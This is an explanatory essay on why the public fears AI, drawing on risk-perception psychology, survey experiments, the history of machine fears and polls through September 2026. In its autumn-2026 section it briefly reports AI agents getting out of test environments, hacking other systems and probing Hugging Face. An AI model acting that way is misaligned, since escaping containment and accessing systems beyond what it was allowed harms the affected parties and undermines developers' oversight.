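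Other workers have watched AI do part of their job and concluded that they could lose it. Seeing this firsthand is better evidence of AI's abilities than a headline, but their conclusion also assumes that their employer will need fewer people as a result. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts this. He compares a job to a sandwich in which the filling shrinks as AI takes over the core tasks, while the bread, the work of checking and supervising, gets thicker. The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep employees for reasons that have little to do with output, such as having someone to share the blame.

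So far, payroll records support fears of losing work to AI for beginners but not for experienced workers. A 23-year-old who wants to work in customer service or software can point to a measured fall in hiring, though its cause is disputed. A 45-year-old programmer has equally good evidence of what AI can do, but little evidence that people like them are losing their jobs because of it. For both groups, most of the data describe the effects of weaker systems than today's. Figures that end in 2025 can't offer much reassurance to anyone whose work AI learned to do only this year, because firms have hardly had time to respond.

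Even a small risk can justify worry if the loss would be severe. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people who lose jobs in AI-exposed occupations take about five weeks longer to find new work, and that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest. A 45-year-old programmer with a mortgage could put the chance of losing their job to AI at 3%, well below the average answer, and still be sensible to save more and learn new skills.

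## What makes a future danger frightening

Two programmers who both put their chance of losing work to AI at 3% may feel very differently about it, and either may be more afraid of something much less likely. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some dangers frighten people more than others that are equally likely or deadly. They worked mostly on hazards such as nuclear power, floods and electric shocks, but four of their explanations also lead to predictions about AI that partly conflict.

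### Dread and the unknown

*What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues. In the original study, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine scales. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill can prevent the harm, how new the risk is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The nine ratings largely reduced to two factors. "Dread" was high for hazards that could kill many people at once, would probably be fatal and caused a gut feeling of horror. The "unknown" factor was high for risks that were new, involuntary, slow to show their effects and poorly understood.

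Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. In *Rating the Risks*, an account of related studies by the same group, League members and students rated it the riskiest of the 30, while experts rated it much lower. The experts' ratings closely followed each activity's annual deaths, but the public's did so only loosely. Many people seem to have been thinking of a disaster that had not happened. Nearly 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected it to kill at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths.

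Ratings of dread and deadliness, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, almost perfectly predicted how risky League members and students rated the 30 hazards. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people supplied all the numbers, and anyone who thinks a technology is risky will probably also call it deadly. Still, when Fox-Glassman and Weber put the questions to 83 Americans online in 2013, the ranking of risks had hardly changed, and dread had more influence on it than in 1978. Participants still rated nuclear power as riskier than cars, which kill and injure far more people.

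AI was not among the 30 hazards, but a superintelligence would score near the top of almost every scale, since it would be new and poorly understood, could kill everyone at once, and would endanger people who never agreed to the risk. We would therefore expect people to rate it among the riskiest technologies, and most do express concern when a pollster asks about human survival. But superintelligence ranked near the bottom of the list in the Clearer Thinking study. Dread may better explain how bad people think a danger would be than whether they expect it. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread intensely but consider fairly unlikely. In addition, all 30 hazards already existed, so participants never had to decide whether a hazard was real. And because the researchers asked about the risk of dying, we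 can learn little about job loss from their results.

### What comes easily to mind

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called availability. In one experiment, they asked whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, but K is more common as the third letter.

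People who judge AI's dangers by how easily examples come to mind will overrate the harms they have met or heard about recently. This habit, called availability, can explain fear of present AI if the first example is a chatbot that invented a fact, or fear of future AI if it is *The Terminator*. The typed answers to Pew suggest that most people think first of laziness and misinformation.

Statistics can correct false impressions of some dangers. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein contrast car accidents, for which extensive data exist, with hazards that were new when they wrote, such as recombinant DNA research. An AI takeover is an even harder case, because there are no past takeovers to count.

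Stories can widen the range of harms that people think of. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people named ways that AI in healthcare could do harm. Among people who had not read a story, 79% of answers fell into three categories: worse health, loss of services and loss of privacy. People who had read a story gave more varied answers, and those who had also discussed one gave the most varied. Only this last group mentioned political harms or violence.

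The researchers measured the variety of answers with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. H is highest when the answers are spread evenly. H was 2.3 without a story, 2.9 with one and 3.7 with a discussion, equivalent to an even spread over about 5, 8 and 13 of the 17 categories. However, participants only had to name harms and may have thought some of them far-fetched.

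### Fear that ignores the odds

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that people consider probability when they assess a danger, but that their emotional reaction depends more on how vividly they can picture the outcome and how soon they expect it.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants waited through a countdown for a painful electric shock. The stronger the shock they expected, the more their bodies reacted, as measured by heart rate and skin conductance. The stated probability of a shock made no difference unless it was zero. In another experiment, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome.

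| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A brief, painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amount people would pay to avoid losing money rose roughly in line with the probability of the loss. But they would pay less than 50% more to avoid a shock, which they could imagine feeling, when it was 99 times as likely.

Fear also tends to grow as an event approaches, even when people don't think it has become more likely. In one experiment, people told to expect a shock in 12 minutes had lower heart rates than people told to expect it in three or six. In another, Ned Welch offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Six of the nine who agreed backed out when the time came. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds.

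Experience with a danger can change how people react to it without changing how likely they think it is. People who have been in a flood, or know someone who has, are more likely to buy flood insurance, and Loewenstein and colleagues report that this remains true after accounting for how likely they think another flood is. By analogy, a worker who has seen AI replace a colleague may be more afraid than one who hasn't, even if both think they are equally likely to lose their own jobs.

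If fear of AI works like fear of electric shocks, a person who lowers their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 50% to 1% will be almost as afraid as before. Most of the fear would arise when they first came to think a catastrophe was possible. Fear should also rise as the expected date approaches, so Christiano's warning about the next three years should frighten people more than a warning about the next 50. But the participants in these experiments knew that the shocks were real and only minutes away, and people may react differently to a forecast about something that has never happened.

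A danger also has to be easy to picture. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that evolution has prepared people to fear snakes and heights but not guns or cars, which they may recognise as dangerous without feeling afraid. On this account, AI would be more like guns and cars. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI as if it were human may make speculative dangers more vivid, though researchers have not established how much difference this makes. In Carpenter and Young's experiment, calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made no difference.

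### Dangers that feel far away

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory offers a reason why remote dangers leave people unmoved. On this theory, the more distant something feels, the more abstractly people think about it. *Climate Change From a Distance* describes four kinds of distance, based on when an event happens, where, to whom, and whether it happens at all. *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory* uses a conference as an example of distance in time. If the conference is a year away, a person might think of it as a chance to learn about new research, but if it is tomorrow, they think about ironing their trousers. In research from 1998, Liberman and Trope found that practical matters, such as whether one has time to attend, influence people's decisions more as the event approaches.

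For most people, superintelligence is distant in all four ways. They don't know whether or when it will arrive, the companies that might build it are elsewhere, and it would threaten humanity in general rather than particular households. The theory predicts that they will think of it abstractly and feel little fear.

Job loss is easier to imagine, but it too may feel distant, since people worry less about their own job than about other people's. Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle*, which analyses a Pew survey of workers, finds that this gap is smaller among heavy users of AI. They were no more concerned than light users about workers in general, but their concern was more likely to extend to their own job. Using AI may make the danger feel closer, though people whose jobs are exposed to AI may also use it more.

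*Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* finds little evidence that making climate change feel closer, as campaigners often try to do, is enough on its own to change people's behavior. A sense of distance may therefore go along with indifference without causing it.

Dread should make superintelligence one of the most frightening technologies, but its distance should have the opposite effect. Both explanations could be right if they matter at different moments. Distance and availability would affect whether people think of extinction, and dread would affect how they answer once a pollster has mentioned it. This would explain why far more people express the fear when asked than volunteer it. But we fitted this explanation to known results, so experiments would test it better.

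### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran between February and June 2024 to see how news about AI changes what people think of its risks. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and another 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

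Participants then judged existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was how probable they thought the outcome was within the next ten years. "Impact" was how significant they thought it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi added the last two measures because they realised the capability question might mix the two. The table shows how much reading about existential risks changed the average rating. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

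| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing it, as the availability heuristic would predict. The effect was small, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. When participants in the third experiment also rated capability on a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points and no longer significant after the correction.

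The experiments are good evidence that such headlines do not distract readers from present harms, at least immediately after reading. Distraction should have lowered the ratings of immediate risks, but only one rating fell. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks lower, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. This drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose figures imply that any fall was probably no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites the result as support for the view that worries about AI usually add to each other. The first experiment supports this view, since concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, but the later ones show no clear increase.

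#### Do people fear the present more?

People in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones and considered the immediate ones more likely. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents this as greater worry about the present than about the future, which is somewhat more than the experiments support.

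Part of the problem is that the paper counted job loss as a present risk. In a post announcing the paper, Hoes listed job loss among "current threats", along with bias and misinformation. Some people have lost jobs to AI, but most of the Claude users who raised economic displacement with Anthropic had not seen it happen. A respondent who expected AI to replace accountants in 2032 would have added to the measured concern about immediate risks, even though that fear is a forecast and might require more capable AI. The likelihood question also covered the next ten years for every outcome, so even respondents thinking about biased hiring software had to make a prediction.

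The comparison also combines timing with severity. Hoes and Gilardi found that people consider ordinary harms more likely than catastrophic ones. This could be partly because bias and misinformation already exist, but the results can't show how much that contributes, since people would probably call a moderate harm likelier than extinction even if both were ten years away. To find out whether people fear the present more, researchers would need to compare harms of similar severity, such as jobs AI has already taken and jobs it might take by 2035.

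None of the three measures covers how afraid people feel. The impact ratings are also hard to take literally, because participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and even benefits as about equal in impact. Few people who thought it through would consider human extinction about as significant as biased software. Perhaps participants gave a high number to anything that sounded important, which left little room to rate worse outcomes higher.

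### Being told that AI is close

If nearness makes a danger frightening, people who read that AI will take jobs within two years should worry more than people who read that it will take them in 36 years. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who also worked on the 2018 survey of timelines, tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the experiment. Three groups read that experts predicted "transformative AI", meaning advances in machine learning and robotics that could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their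 views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports in its abstract that reading any of the three forecasts made people modestly more worried on average, but that a closer date generally did not add to the worry. The university's news article describes people given shorter timelines as slightly more anxious, but reports that worry rose significantly only in the 2060 group. That result counts against the idea that an early date is especially frightening, though it does not show that 2060 frightened people more than 2026, because the difference between those two groups could still be due to chance. The forecasts also barely changed people's estimates of when jobs would disappear, and they did not change support for retraining, limits on automation or a basic income.

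Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than claims of imminent disruption. They did not test this, but it would explain why the date mattered less than in the shock experiments, where participants had good reason to believe the experimenter. The early date may also have been nothing new to some people. In the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, the median respondent who gave a date already expected AGI within two years. Finally, reading a year in a paragraph may do little to make an event feel close, in which case the experiment changed the stated date but not the psychological distance.

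The experiment took place in March 2024, when AI could do much less. Americans who read then that AI might replace software engineers by 2026 had to take the experts' word for it. Many people could now compare the same warning with what they have seen AI do at work, and might react differently.

### A talk and a story

A long argument can change people's estimates of AI risk more than a headline can, at least among those who choose to hear it. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could end humanity. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how likely the audience thought it was,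 before and after the event, that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continue largely without outside interference. People answered by choosing one of seven probability ranges.

About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Of those 89, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Their average estimate, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up a full range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but a few changed answers can cause a jump that large.

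The talk changed newcomers' estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show much. The share of the audience very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%.

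Kestin and Soares wrote the paper about their own event, and they are open about its limits. People who attend a talk on this subject are unusual, and this audience's median estimate beforehand was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. After an hour of arguments for a high risk, some may have felt pressure to give a higher number, even in an anonymous survey. No comparison group heard a different talk, and no later survey checked whether the change lasted. Estimates of probability also don't measure fear, so we can't tell from them whether anyone left more frightened.

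In a randomised experiment with 314 people, reported in *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, reading stories that emphasised AI's control over humans made people more anxious that AI would replace them at work. The strength of the effect depended on how useful people thought AI was, but not on how easy they found it to use.

This fits older research on how fear spreads. Loewenstein and colleagues describe cage-raised monkeys that were not afraid of snakes until they saw another monkey react to one with fear. Some became afraid almost at once. Other monkeys watched a recording in which the same reaction seemed to be directed at a flower, and they did not learn to fear flowers.

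A second study, of 1,189 people, found that those who saw AI as having more control over humans were more anxious about being replaced. This is a correlation, and anxious people may be quicker to see AI as in control. Neither study measured fear of a takeover, so neither can show that frightening stories make people expect one. But the experiment suggests that a story about AI's power over people can make them worry about something as ordinary as keeping their job. A survey would record that worry as concern about employment, and the respondent might not know that a story had added to it.

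### Belief without priority

People can believe that AI will probably end humanity and still not treat it as an important issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

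The overlap is even smaller than these figures suggest. A quarter of all voters thought human extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2% both expected extinction and made AI a priority. About one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else, and that difference may be due to rounding.

Question wording matters here too. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike respondents to The Argument's question, these voters did not have to weigh AI against the cost of living and health care.

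#### Casual answers

Some of the 27% probably don't believe what they told the pollster, as the conflicting answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 suggest. A voter who chooses "likely" after a few seconds' thought has no reason to change their politics. But casual answers could explain the whole gap only if just 2% or so of voters sincerely expected extinction. In the October poll, 20% of adults called the destruction of humanity very likely. Even if half of those answers were careless, several times as many people would believe in the danger as make it a priority.

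#### Helplessness

Someone who thinks nothing can stop AI may prefer not to think about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, whose authors work for advocacy and campaign organisations, argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people partly because people avoid thinking about death and tend to underestimate exponential growth, and partly because the warnings have no link to their own lives.

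Research on health warnings offers some evidence that fear leads to avoidance. In a 1966 experiment described by Loewenstein and colleagues, visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening film were less willing to have an X-ray, which could have brought bad news, but they cut down on smoking more than the others. A voter worried about superintelligence has no remedy as simple as smoking less, so avoidance may be more tempting.

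Little direct evidence supports this explanation in the case of AI. Naming an issue in a poll takes little effort, and voters regularly name problems, such as inflation, that they cannot solve themselves. For helplessness to keep them from naming AI, it would have to make them stop thinking about AI altogether or doubt that any government could control it. The Argument's figures don't show whether people who expect extinction think anyone can prevent it.

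#### Distance

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger of AI remains theoretical for voters who see no effect in their own lives, and that opinion could change quickly once they do. Jain compares this with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls showed beforehand that overturning it was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, and the exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain and Yank-Jacobs describe as the most exposed to AI. That fits their argument, though Americans worried about losing factory jobs long before chatbots existed.

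Menon and Zhang's results suggest that telling people the danger is close would not be enough, since an early date changed neither people's forecasts nor the policies they supported. Jain and Yank-Jacobs are describing a stronger influence, seeing the effects for oneself. Political parties also do little to help voters see AI as an issue to vote on. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies, even though people widely expect it to transform the economy.

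Distance in time probably explains more of the gap than helplessness does, but part of its effect may come from how the polls word their questions. A poll about top issues prompts voters to think about what they want from politicians now, while a question about extinction can cover any future date. A voter who expects AI to end humanity in 2060 can honestly name rent and health care as this year's most important issues. The 2009 experiment on the wording of the "most important problem" question found a similar difference for global warming.

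## Whether fear has risen as AI has improved

The idea that people fear AI because of what it can already do does not fit the evidence well. If it were true, fear should have been rare before capable machines existed and should have grown as they improved. But writers imagined machines overpowering humanity a century before the first chatbot, and Americans' general concern about AI is no higher than in 2023, when no AI could have won the International Mathematical Olympiad.

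### Fears from before capable machines

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called *Darwin among the Machines* in a Christchurch newspaper. Butler argued that machines, from the lever to the steamship, had developed far faster than animals had evolved. He concluded that because people maintain machines and keep building better ones, "we are ourselves creating our own successors", who would one day keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs. The letter is partly a joke, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine. But Butler, whose evidence was clocks and steam engines, was extrapolating much as people do today, from the speed of past improvement to a future in which humans have lost control.

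Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) was based even less on any existing machine. It introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers who replace human labour everywhere, then revolt and kill almost everyone. Čapek was projecting from mass production and the way industry treated its human workers.

By 1960 Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener drew on such programs to warn that a machine that learns may find strategies its designer did not foresee. If it acts much faster than people do, they may notice a mistake only after the damage is done, so Wiener argued that they should be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. Draughts programs were harmless,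 so he was extrapolating from them to what could go wrong if learning machines helped to run a war.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, made the argument without relying on any existing program. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a hypothetical machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence was far behind. This argument was largely hopeful at first, though it now frightens people. Good thought such a machine would probably exist before 2000 and that humanity's survival depended on building it soon, and he mentioned the difficulty of controlling it only as a condition to be met.

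The American alarm about automation in the early 1960s involved far more people and started from things they could see. Factories were installing automatic machinery, computers were taking over clerical work, and unemployment was 6.7% in 1961. President Kennedy said in 1962 that maintaining full employment while automation replaced workers was the major domestic challenge of the decade. In 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, warning that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost everything with very little human labour. By 1966 unemployment had fallen to 3.8% and the alarm was fading, though computers had kept improving. The fear seems to have followed the job market more closely than it followed the technology.

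These cases show that people can fear machines without having met a capable one, but they come from too few writers to show how common the fear was. Newspapers are a slightly better guide. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz paid online workers to rate paragraphs about AI published in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. The newspaper wrote about AI much more often after 2009, and its coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. But worries about losing control of AI, about its ethics and about its effect on work grew in the last few years.

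AI was improving quickly in those years, particularly at recognising images. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's best-known warning also date from that period, both from 2014. Because the progress and the warnings came at the same time, we can't say which of them made journalists more worried. Polls from 2023 and 2026 have the same problem.

### General concern since 2021

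Pew Research Center has asked Americans almost every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. McClain and Park report the results from every survey, overall and by age.

| More concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
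| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The total has stayed within two percentage points since then, even though concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 were the least concerned age group in 2023, but by 2026 they were more concerned than every other age group except people over 65.

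Other measures have moved differently. Gallup found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years before they cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). AI improved in each of these years, so a simple link between its abilities and people's attitudes can't explain a fall, a plateau and a rise.

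#### Attention

The timing of the jump suggests that public attention to AI mattered more than its abilities. Concern had barely moved in Pew's 2022 survey, which took place in mid-December, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The jump appeared in the next survey, in the summer of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the open letter that called for a pause and the statement on extinction. The original ChatGPT release mainly let millions of people try a model that was not much more advanced than those OpenAI already offered to programmers.

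If many people formed their first opinion of AI in those months and then kept it, we would expect concern to jump and then level off. This explanation is less convincing for people under 30, whose concern rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, long after AI had stopped being a novelty.

#### A limit in the question

Measured concern could also have levelled off because Pew's question doesn't record how strongly people feel it. Someone whose mild unease grew into dread would be counted the same way. The share of people who are mainly concerned could still rise, since 37% chose "equally concerned and excited" in 2026 and 9% were mainly excited.

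Offering a middle answer also affects the result. Roser (2026) compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and points out that many people choose a middle answer when they can, and that fewer then report a positive view. More people were negative than positive in all five. In Quinnipiac's question about daily life, people with mixed feelings must choose harm or good, or decline to answer. A slight change of mood among them could produce an 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's figures and hardly show in Pew's. The plateau is therefore weaker evidence that feelings stayed the same than it first appears.

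#### Getting used to AI

Perhaps each improvement in AI frightens people while everyday use calms them, and the two effects cancel out. The fall among people aged 50 to 64 fits this explanation, as does Anthropic's finding that daily users worried less than the general public about every harm on its list. Young adults don't fit it, because most of them use chatbots, yet McClain and Park report that they are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as help it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* also reports that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it.

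Heavier use of AI has even been associated with more fear of extinction. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users at the time probably also read a lot about AI, including the warnings, so using it may not have caused their concern. But the result makes it hard to argue that familiarity generally reassures people.

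#### Improvements that people don't notice

People can react only to the progress they know about. Gallup's figures on driving and advice show that Americans' ratings of AI's abilities have risen only slowly. If fear follows what people believe AI can do, we should expect it to have stayed nearly level. Few Americans use AI for the work on which it has improved most. In a later survey, YouGov found that 19% of men and 7% of women had used it to help with coding, while 48% of all adults had used it to look up an answer. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe would see little difference between the 2024 and 2026 models.

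People's feelings about AI may not change even when they accept that it has improved. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. 3% chose AI alone, and 81% wanted both AI and a human.

Under this explanation, fear could still depend partly on AI's present capability, but as people perceive it. This could also help explain concern among young people, who use AI more than older people and may have a better view of its progress. But they have other reasons for concern. Employers have cut hiring of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and young Americans lean toward the Democrats, who have become more negative about AI. Pew also interviews different people each time, and some who were under 30 in 2021 have since moved into the next age group, so the under-30 figures don't track the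 same people. The figures are compatible with fear of harm already under way, extrapolation from AI's continuing improvement, and political influence.

### Concern about extinction

In surveys, fear of extinction fell instead between April 2023 and the end of 2024. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. YouGov repeated the question with 1,989 people that November, and the total was 43%. A survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024 used the same wording and found 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

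Concern about extinction therefore seems to have fallen by ten points in 20 months, while AI became much better at writing programs and reasoning through long problems. The first survey came within two weeks of the pause letter, when warnings were in the news, so it may have measured a temporary peak. The three surveys also differed greatly in size and perhaps in how they recruited people, which could explain a few of the ten points. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that people grow more afraid of extinction whenever AI becomes more capable.

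In the last of these surveys, concern varied with people's knowledge of AI, and 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about it were concerned. People who follow AI closely may have noticed progress that others missed, or heard more of the warnings.

#### Liberals and conservatives part ways

By September 2026 concern had risen again, though among liberals and not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Total concern must therefore have risen since 2023, unless it fell considerably among people who are neither liberal nor conservative.

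Other studies suggest that the partisan division is recent. In the October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though the small sample could easily miss a modest difference. Demographic and other background characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Rutgers researchers found that the parties switched places on a related question, whether people were confident that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident, but by August 2026 it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Among all adults, confidence hardly changed.

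Donald Trump took office in January 2025, between the two Rutgers surveys. He has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings that it threatens human survival. Democrats may trust AI less because they distrust the people now responsible for it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) supports this explanation with a February survey in which Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI.

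AI improved by the same amount for everyone, so its abilities alone can't explain why liberals and conservatives moved apart. We don't know which group politics has influenced more. Hostility to Trump could have raised concern among liberals while conservatives stayed where they were. It is also possible that AI's progress and warnings about it would have alarmed both groups if loyalty to Trump had not held conservatives at 44%. The second explanation gives AI itself a much larger role. To choose between them, we would need figures from a country where no major party has taken a side on AI.

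Majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation of AI in the Rutgers survey (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans). Another survey by YouGov asked about technology in general, without naming AI, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Part of the gap between the parties on AI may therefore reflect a wider difference in how they feel about technology.

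### The events of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the public heard news of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, warnings from researchers and calls for a slowdown, all within about two weeks. The events began earlier. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared beside a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack. The probing therefore happened by mid-July.

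By 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (Overton, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Coxon was describing what insiders expect from future systems, specifically superintelligence that improves itself.

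The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) calls Coxon's resignation the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry. Nikitas's *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (2026) lists nine other researchers, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, who resigned and spoke out. By 16 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for slower development. Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

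Coxon's language soon appeared in politics. Common Dreams reports on a video in which a speaker cites the whistleblowers as evidence that companies are "gambling with our lives". The speaker asks for a pause on new models and data centres even if the chance of disaster is only 5%.

#### What the September polls measured

Several pollsters ran surveys during these weeks, and each asked about something different. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Four other polls published more detailed figures.

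| Poll | Date in September | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Economist/YouGov, in YouGov | 18–21 | Seriousness of AI's risks | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |
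| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published on the 30th | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

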